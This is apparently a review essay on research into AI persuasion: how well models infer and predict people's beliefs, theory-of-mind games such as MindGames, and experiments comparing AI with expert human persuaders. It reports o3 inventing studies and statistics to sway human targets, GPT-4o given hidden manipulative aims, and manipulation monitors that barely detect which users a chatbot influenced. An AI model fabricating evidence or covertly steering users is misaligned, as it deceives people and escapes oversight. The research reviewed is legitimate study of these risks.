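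Plain models were also easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The version with the network in its prompt started out almost certain that felons should not regain the right to vote, and its agreement with restoring that right rose by 92 points when the persuader argued for it. When it started out almost certain that they should regain it, arguments against did not change its level of agreement.

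An agent trained against a target like this could learn to repeat itself and to make an effort on only one side of an issue, an extreme form of the soft-user problem. Rankings of serious persuaders also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against the network than against the other two targets.

The network's ranking is more believable for the lowest-ranked persuader, but the network's design makes that result likely because a bare assertion provides little information for the update. The researchers compared the six persuaders only on simulated targets, so it is still unclear which simulator ranks the other five correctly.

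### Predicting whether a real person will change their mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well models predict which replies change a person's mind. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that supplied ToMAP's training topics, where posters mark the replies that change their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and were shown each reply separately. Random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at about 59%, and GPT-4o mini the least, at about 54%.

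The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so they seem to make some of the same mistakes about what persuades people. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to replies that brought in something new. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Model error does not explain all of the disagreement with people, since a good reply may have failed only because the original poster never read it.

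A model with detailed information about a person may still fail to track how their beliefs change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each of 391 people with a simulated counterpart that had the same starting opinion, demographics and personality scores. Both read the same three comments on a topic such as universal basic income. People's opinions changed little overall, and the counterparts reproduced these changes poorly.

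Unlike those two studies, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used conversations. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 of them. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. In four of the experiment's six versions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these versions had a harmful aim, such as selling the person something, and the other two had a prosocial one. In three of the six versions, GPT-4o had a profile of the person.

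Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. Their ratings changed by an average of about 16 points out of 100, up or down. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts and the starting ratings and asked them to predict the final ratings.

| Model | Correlation with the real change | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points | Correlation when given the person's profile |
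|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.46 means that GPT-4o's predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in how far people's ratings moved, but the errors are still large. Always predicting no change would also give an average error of about 16 points, and only GPT-4o clearly did better. Some of the correlation may come from the starting ratings, since a person who starts at 95 can hardly go up. The models' biases were small and went in both directions, so there was no shared tendency to overestimate or underestimate how easily people are persuaded.

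The profile, which included age, income, personality scores, moral values and life goals, helped DeepSeek a little and made almost no difference to the other models. Most of the information these models could use was apparently already in the conversation and the starting rating.

All four models' predictions were least accurate when GPT-4o had used a profile to pursue a prosocial aim, with correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34. GPT-4o's predictions were best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the persuader had used a profile to pursue a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that blunter tactics make the outcome easier to predict. All four models are old and newer ones may do better, though GPT-5.5's results on ChangeMyView don't suggest a dramatic improvement.

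### Manipulative text and changed minds

Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing ways of detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's beliefs. They had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier research on deception and manipulation. Its ratings of general persuasiveness correlated weakly (0.14) with the size of the belief change. The other eight scores, which covered things like untruthfulness, unfairness and the use of manipulative tactics, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, which is effectively zero.

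The detectors may still be good at detecting manipulation, because a crude guilt trip is manipulative even if it leaves someone unmoved, and sound advice can change a person's mind without any manipulation. But a company that monitored its chatbot only with these detectors would learn very little about which users the chatbot was influencing.

### Reading a hesitant target

To choose its next message, a model must estimate the target's current state, which ought to be easier than predicting how far they will move in the end. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests such estimates with multiple-choice questions about 525 written dialogues. In one, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. After each message, the model has to say what Bob and Alice want, believe and intend.

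GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 99% of the time, which is easy because it never changes. It identified what the target wanted only 50% of the time, or 69% when it reasoned step by step. The best of the eight models scored 71% on this question, compared with 85% for people and 33% for guessing. The models did better on the target's beliefs about the persuader's attitude, where GPT-4o scored 80% and people 88%.

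Most mistakes about the target's wishes came in the middle of a dialogue. Alice's refusal at the start is easy to recognise, and so is a target's agreement at the end. In between, Alice says that the tour sounds intriguing but she still wants to shop. An agent most needs a good estimate of the target's wishes at this point, because the target could still agree or refuse.

Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If an agent's estimate is right 70% of the time in each round, and its errors are independent, it will be right in all five rounds of a conversation only 17% of the time. GPT-4o answered every question about the target's desire correctly in 19% of the dialogues, and people did so in 61%. Reasoning step by step lowered GPT-4o's figure to 7%, even though it raised the score on individual questions.

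Language models wrote these dialogues, and another model labelled most of the target's desires after three graduate students had labelled a sample. The human scores also came from three graduate students. An answer therefore counts as correct if it matches the label, which no real person can confirm because the target is fictional. *RealCompanion* (2026) objects to such tests in general, because a simulated user's desires are set by its instructions. It argues that a guess about someone's mental state is worth scoring only against what a real person wanted.

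The models tested in *PersuasiveToM* date from 2024, but newer ones may not be much better at inferring the target's desire. On the version of this task that Ma and colleagues adapted for TTBYS, GPT-5 did about as well as the best of the older models did on the original.

### Signs of persuasion inside a model

A model may hold information about the target that it doesn't express when someone asks it a question. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for such information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They had GPT-4o write about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful persuasion dialogues and ran these through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. For the activations $h$ at a given point in the text, the probe computes

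$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

a weighted sum of the activations turned into two probabilities, one for "persuaded" and one for "not persuaded". Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone.

The researchers then applied the probe message by message to new conversations. In human fundraising conversations, which lasted about ten rounds, its predictions of who would donate were most accurate from the fourth to the sixth round, when people usually say whether they will give. Accuracy fell afterwards, as the conversation turned to practicalities and goodbyes. In dialogues written by language models, the predictive signal appeared only in the last round or two. The synthetic targets in these dialogues tend to hold out until the end and then agree, so an agent that practised on them might keep pushing real people who had made up their minds much earlier.

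The probe can mistake friendliness for agreement. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the person said that they chose their own charities, then rose again when they wished the persuader a nice day. A similar probe for personality gave a person a much lower agreeableness score after they asked a clarifying question. None of the methods Jaipersaud and colleagues tried measured personality reliably, which is unsurprising because a short chat about a charity reveals little about it.

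The results show that a small model's activations contain some information about whether persuasion is working as a conversation proceeds. The study didn't test whether a persuader uses that information, because Llama only read other people's conversations and the researchers didn't edit its activations to see what would change. Holmov and colleagues did make such edits in their study of inferred user traits. The test was also somewhat artificial because both datasets contained few failed persuasion attempts, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. A probe could therefore get some of its score by distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

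### Is the estimate good enough to use?

Models are fairly good at recognising what a person has just made clear. They are much worse at judging what someone believes when that person is wavering, and worse still at predicting how far an argument will change a particular person's mind. Whether an agent should act on estimates of this quality depends on what it would do without them.

The best models score about 70% on questions about a target's desires. If the bike shop's agent identified its target's main worry that often, its matching argument would succeed 45% of the time, 5 percentage points more than the weaker generic argument and 10 points less than the stronger one. The benchmark score is only a rough guide, because recognising a worry may be easier or harder than answering the benchmark's questions. The agent could also ask what the worry is, which models can't do when they judge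 a finished transcript.

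## Do models find out what they need to know about a target?

To ask a useful question, an agent has to notice that it lacks some fact about the target and see how the answer would change its next message. Moore and colleagues treat this skill as part of planning theory of mind. The term comes from a 2022 article by Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman, and means using a causal model of someone's mind to plan how to change what that person believes or does. Maya's fundraiser, for example, might reason that the audited accounts will persuade her only if she is worried about waste, and so ask her about waste before mentioning the accounts.

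### What a false-belief story leaves out

The story about Sally's marble requires no such planning. The test-taker takes no part in the story, already has every relevant fact, and can answer with a rule of thumb about where people look.

A model may not need a rule about people to pass a theory-of-mind test. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, gets the right answer. They gave it stories in which a character misses a change, stories in which a photograph shows a scene from before a change, and Python code in which one list is either a copy of another or a second name for it. A copy keeps its old values when the original changes, much as Sally keeps her old belief when she misses a change.

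The researchers copied the output of one attention head (a component that passes information between words) at a time from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer shifted. Largely the same heads tracked the mismatch between an old record and the current facts in all three tasks. The heads' effects on the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their effects on the code task. A signal extracted from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one extracted from the belief stories did, though transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker.

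So the model seems to handle Sally's belief largely as an out-of-date record. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether belief-specific processing also contributes. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that models' theory of mind is tied to their pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. That would make theory of mind a more social skill than tracking out-of-date records.

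A causal model of the mind should also work the same way in different settings. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two logically identical puzzles. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a distant basket, depending on which fruit he likes and what he thinks each contains. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. GPT-4o's predictions about the fruit were sensible, but they correlated at only 0.48 with its predictions about the films. Its inferences about beliefs correlated well between the two puzzles (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly correlated at all (0.18). This is a problem for a persuader that needs to know what someone wants.

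GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models that reason before answering cope better with altered versions of the classic stories, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and they doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

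### A game where telling everything loses

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced MindGames, a game that a persuader can't win reliably without considering the target's state. The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five, and likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute.

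The table shows an illustrative game with the same structure as the researchers' example. This target likes all three attributes, so an increase counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. At the start, the target knows every effect except the four in bold.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two disclosures | Score after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
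| B | 0 | **+1** | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | **−1** | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader discloses that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader also discloses the two facts about B, the target switches to B and the persuader loses. Disclosing only that A speeds up development isn't enough, because this only ties A with C, and the automated target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice when options tie.

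Targets' likes and dislikes vary from game to game. Some targets dislike safety, speed and trust, so an argument that works in one game can fail in another.

In the Revealed condition, the persuader is told what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single message. In the Hidden condition, it has to find out what the target knows and likes by talking to them. Comparing the two shows how much worse the persuader does when it isn't given this information.

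A persuader could also win by luck. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader states $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The researchers used a rounder 10% as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5% afterwards.

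### A target that answers only when asked

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments in which people and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played the persuader. The last two columns give averages per game.

| Target | Persuader | Success, Revealed | Success, Hidden | Questions, Hidden | Disclosures, Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 65% | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | People | 22% | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
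| People playing assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People playing assigned values | People | 35% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The target in the first experiment was a simple program called the "rational bot". It treated every disclosure as true and always picked the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. GPT-4o sorted each incoming message into disclosures and questions, and the bot's replies were scripted.

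Each kind of persuader played about 200 games in each condition. When o3 could see the bot's state, it succeeded about three times as often as people. When it couldn't, it did no better than chance, and people clearly beat it.

For example, in the first three messages of one published Hidden game, o3 praised proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It asked about the bot's preferences only in its fourth message, and learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, so the bot ignored the claim and o3 lost.

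People did no better when they could see the bot's state than when they couldn't. The game may overload them, since a persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. Some people never won and others won every time. The comparison between conditions is also imperfect for people, because the researchers had to rerun the Revealed games later after an error.

### People as targets

In the second experiment, the instructions told each human target which attributes to pretend to like or dislike, and targets earned a dollar whenever they made the best choice by those values. In the Hidden condition, o3 now won 51% of its games, although it asked fewer than 0.5 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the Revealed condition, where it asked more questions (2.2 per game) even though it already had the answers.

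In the third experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about. o3 again did about as well as people in the Hidden condition and significantly better in the Revealed one.

The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18 games. The researchers dropped a game if the target's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't fit that target's values. This rule removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third, on top of about 50 unfinished games in each. For o3 in the third experiment, it left 18 of 83 Revealed games and 23 of 83 Hidden ones.

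When the researchers included the games they had dropped, o3's gain from seeing the target's state in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant. o3 still outperformed human persuaders in the Revealed condition, and its lead in the Hidden condition became significant in the third experiment. So there is decent evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do in this game, but only weak evidence about how much it gains from information about the person it is persuading.

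The 7.5% baseline is also less suitable for human targets, because it describes a persuader who states facts at random to a perfectly consistent bot. A person who made the final choice at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, close to the 34% and 37% that human persuaders achieved in the Hidden condition. Most targets were evidently not choosing at random, since their final choice in the second experiment matched the bot's in 61% of games. Even so, a group of targets who chose twice, with no persuasion in between, would have given a better baseline.

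### Why people gave in where the bot did not

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planned reasoning about the target's mental states. For their best evidence, they took the facts that each persuader had disclosed to a human target and worked out what the bot would have chosen on hearing them. In the Hidden games of the second experiment, o3's success rate would have fallen from 51% to 2%, and the human persuaders' from 34% to 2%, so hardly any of these successes depended on disclosing the right pair of facts.

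Human targets made the game easier in several ways, including by volunteering information, as when they asked which option would be best for the environment. An agent that hears this doesn't need to ask what the target values, so cooperative targets partly turn a Hidden game into a Revealed one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used the volunteered information to choose the right facts, those facts would have worked on the bot too.

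Ties also helped persuaders with human targets. In the illustrative game, a persuader who mentions only that A speeds up development makes A and C look equally good. The bot would stay with C, but a person with nothing to lose might go along with the persuader. In 20% of games in the second experiment, the human target chose differently from how the bot would have, but the two choices looked equally good on the information disclosed. In another 19%, the human's choice was better than the bot's when judged by all nine effects, so agreeing with the persuader was often reasonable.

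Other successes probably came from arguments that the bot can't process. In one game, o3 said that tight safety controls often hide problems, which could lead the target to value those controls less. It also made things up. In a game about school lunches, the persuader knows only how each plan affects the budget, student choice and animal welfare, but o3 cited studies showing that too much choice leads children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays. In a game about ocean energy, it promised turbines that would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. The bot ignores these claims because it registers only the nine effects, but a human target can't easily check them. The study doesn't measure how many of o3's successes depended on such inventions, so it may overstate what an honest agent could achieve with the same approach.

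The researchers also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding targets with information. Their own analysis gives this little support. The number of facts disclosed had no clear relationship with success, and in the second experiment, persuaders who wrote longer messages did worse. (They may have written more because the target was resisting.)

A modest form of the conclusion holds up. In this game, o3 could persuade people about half the time while asking them almost nothing. Information about the target may still help. In the second experiment, o3 did 15 percentage points better when it could see the target's state, a sizable difference but too uncertain to rely on. As in the bike shop example, a model has less to gain from asking when the generic approach already works well.

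### Unable to ask, or not in the habit?

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 works by association and lacks a causal model of minds. They acknowledge that its failure with the bot could have other causes, such as trouble with memory or multi-step planning, or errors by the program that classified its messages.

The classifier is unlikely to be the main cause of o3's poor results. In a check of 74 messages, it agreed with a human rater on 89% of judgements about disclosures and 95% about questions, though it missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained disclosures. But the same classifier handled the Revealed games, where o3 did well, and the games in which people beat o3. Trouble working out which facts to disclose is also an unlikely cause, because o3 managed that in the Revealed condition.

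The 2025 study has more direct evidence, from an older OpenAI model, o1-preview. It too did well in Revealed games (78%) and poorly in Hidden ones. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and a disclosure that spoils the game can't be undone. People also made use of the conversation. None had persuaded the bot after one message, but about 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

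Moore and colleagues then changed the Hidden game in several ways, with 20 games per version. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Showing it one perfectly played game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose from a menu in every round, either to ask or to disclose something, raised the rate to 80%, about the same as its rate in the Revealed games.

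Twenty games is a small number, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Once the menu made o1-preview consider asking a question, it asked the right things and used the answers well. Its failure to ask without the menu therefore looks more like a bad habit than an inability to reason about someone else's mind. Moore and colleagues offer a similar explanation for o3, which may have learned in training that long, informative messages are rewarded. Their earlier study was stricter, arguing that knowing to ask is itself essential to theory of mind because it requires a model of the other person. The human results support this view, since people got the same instructions and didn't need a menu.

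The menu helped DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, but none of the other versions did. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in all the versions, sometimes about everything the target knew and liked, but won no more often. So a model may fail to ask, or may ask but fail to use the answer, and a builder would have to fix these faults separately.

### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so o3's 6% is a poor guide to what the best agents can do in late 2026. The published MindGames results include no model newer than o3, but two related studies tested newer models.

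In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to change beliefs through actions instead of words. In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. For each task, the models also answered questions about a story in which the same events had already happened. The table gives success rates for the tasks that involved false beliefs.

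| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four models at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It produced the right beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks where it got the questions wrong. This is strong evidence that a question-and-answer test is a poor way to tell whether a model can plan to change a belief.

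GPT-5 also beat the human participants, who had all passed two practice tasks. But the humans' performance varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, and Slater and colleagues caution that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts.

The result is little evidence of how well models elicit information. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen, so the model can work out their beliefs without asking. In this respect the task resembles a Revealed game, where o3 already did well.

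Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, came closer to the Hidden condition. They put teams of AI agents in a simulated house, gave each agent private information and limited the messages it could send. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they shared all their private information, so failures should come mainly from mishandling what others do and don't know. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task three times out of three. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, succeeded in 3% of single attempts but correctly answered direct questions about its partners' knowledge in 44%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the knowing-doing gap.

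The harder tasks exaggerate the gap, because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and a Gemini Pro model did better at acting (39%) than at answering questions (28%). The agents were also cooperating with other programs, and no persuasion was involved. Still, Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withholding information that a partner needed, which suggests that newer models still have trouble when they have to work out what others know.

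Builders can also train models to ask questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) did so with puzzles and simulated respondents, but the skill didn't transfer between its three types of puzzle. A model trained on puzzles therefore seems unlikely to ask a hesitant donor the right questions.

A donor may also withhold the answer. The rational bot always tells the truth about what it knows and likes. *RPS* (2026), a study of models that interview people in areas such as law and health, instead assumes that users may conceal facts, including ones that reflect badly on them. If Maya is embarrassed about her debts, she may say that she'll think about it. The agent then has to decide whether to believe her, ask again or drop the subject, which it never has to do with a target who always answers truthfully.

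## How much of AI persuasion comes from adapting to the person

An agent that asks few questions can still adapt, because people reveal a lot in ordinary replies. To measure how much adapting adds to persuasion, researchers would ideally compare two agents that make equally good arguments at equal length, only one of which can use the target's replies. Published experiments only approximate this comparison, because each adds or removes some part of the cycle of inferring a person's state and acting on it, and usually changes something else as well.

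### A conversation or a page of text

One way to stop an agent from adapting is to allow it a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue. Some then talked to a language model that argued for one side, others read a 200-word message written by a model, and a control group got no persuasion. Everyone then rated their agreement again.

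Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points further than the control group, and its conversations moved people 2.94 points further than the message. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 6.9 and 3.60. The researchers describe conversation as 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, though the first figure should be 48% if 6.1 is the right baseline. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the change.

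Conversations differ from messages in many ways besides adaptation. The average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read, so the model had time to make many more points. Participants also had to write about the issue themselves, and a message that needs an answer is harder to skim. An agent that barely used what people wrote would still gain some persuasive benefit from these differences.

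Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, removed one of these differences by keeping the facts the same. Their essay, chatbot and text-based game all presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact. People rated the chatbot best, and it made the topic seem more important to them. The chatbot could still fit its wording to the person, but it hardly does so in the published example. When the person says they would spend the money saved by giving up driving on a laptop and a phone, the chatbot calls this an awesome idea and moves on to carbon emissions, which it had to cover anyway. These results are people's own impressions, which can mislead. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

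Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders from seven studies. On average, there was almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, and thegap was not significantly different in conversations than in single messages. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, because conversation could help models and people equally and leave the gap unchanged. The sample was also too small to rule much out. Conversation did come out ahead when the researchers took the model and the subject into account, but they warn that this analysis may be fitting noise.

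A chatbot that responds to people doesn't steer them very far unless someone tells it to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used search, 26.8% when they used a chatbot with no instructions to persuade, and 61% when the chatbot was told to persuade. Random choice would have given 20%.

### A profile in advance

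The 2025 experiments also tested what happens when a model knows something about the person before it starts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- They added the person's first rating, and the reasons the person had given for it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and with details such as age, party and trust in AI.
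- They gave the same information to a second model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. None of the three methods added more than one point.

This is good evidence that a profile adds little to persuasion in a political conversation. It is much weaker evidence that adaptation adds little, because the models without a profile could still read everything people wrote. Knowing from the start that Maya suspected charities of waste would have saved her agent one question. The most successful prompt in these experiments also told the model to adapt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reused the prompt, quotes its instruction to remain "flexible enough to respond authentically to the user's specific statements and questions".

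Results elsewhere are mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched people's psychological profiles. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites short online debates in which a model given basic demographic information about people changed their minds more often than human debaters did. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the demographic information, because the model and the humans differed in many other ways.

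*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers use personal information in different ways. Some tell people that a message is meant for them, which may simply make them pay attention. Others give people facts about themselves, or match the argument to whatever is stopping the person from acting. Only the last resembles what Maya's agent did when it asked for two dollars.

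Tailoring may matter more for beliefs that people hold for unusual reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling or tailored enough. It seems plausible that a general leaflet would miss the detail that convinced someone. But GPT-4 Turbo both supplied good evidence and tailored it to the person, so we can't tell how much of the 20% drop came from the tailoring.

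### What worked better than a profile

The table compares the effect of personal information with the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025.

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with open models | 2.32 |
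| A reward model that picks each reply, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts, and the models persuaded people most when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. Prompts that led to more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

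One of the other prompts told models to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out a person's views thoroughly before offering any arguments. This was the closest these experiments came to testing elicitation, and it worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The conversations lasted about seven rounds, so asking questions probably took time that the model could have used to present facts. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in another experiment. Human persuaders were better at asking about the participant, while the AI wrote eight sentences to their two and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands.

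The gain from the reward model is harder to interpret. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone, given the conversation so far. In each round, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. Its choice could depend on what the person had said, so part of the gain the researchers attribute to training may come from adapting to the person.

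With the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The 0.30 estimate comes from comparing prompts and may not hold here. The rest of the gain could come from clearer writing, better facts or a better fit to the person. A reward model that saw only the persuader's side of the conversation would help tell these apart.

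More claims also meant more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the prompt about facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling Llama-3.1-405B to make things up led to more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

### Experts against AI at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, all given the prompt about facts and evidence. The people whom the debaters and models tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking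 to a human or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its prompt and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

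The researchers then made the AI write shorter messages and respond more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. The restricted version wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, similar to a debater's length and speed. These limits lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and the difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). They also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

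The restricted AI could still read and respond to every reply, but it only tied with the expert debaters. If models beat experts by understanding people better, it should have kept at least some of its lead, so the lead seems to depend on how much the AI writes and how fast. But the debaters were also reading replies and adapting, so the tie doesn't show how much either side gained from adapting.

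A large supply of facts can also take the place of knowledge about the person. Suppose that 20 facts are relevant to a policy and that only two of them would sway a particular person. Someone who mentions $n$ of the facts at random includes at least one of those two with probability

$$1-\frac{(20-n)(19-n)}{20\times 19}.$$

The chance of including a fact that persuades the person is 28% with three facts and 85% with 12. A persuader who knew the person well would need only one fact, so this knowledge adds 72 percentage points when there is time for three facts and 15 when there is time for 12. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the greater chance of including a fact that works as one possible reason why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might also add a little by itself, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish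 between these explanations.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the differences in persuasion, either. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% rise that implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Diminishing returns probably don't explain this, because the full AI made 37 claims and was another 4.2 points more persuasive. When the researchers analysed all the conversations together, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

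The debaters may have chosen facts that suited the person, or they may simply have argued better. There is little evidence that listening helped. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

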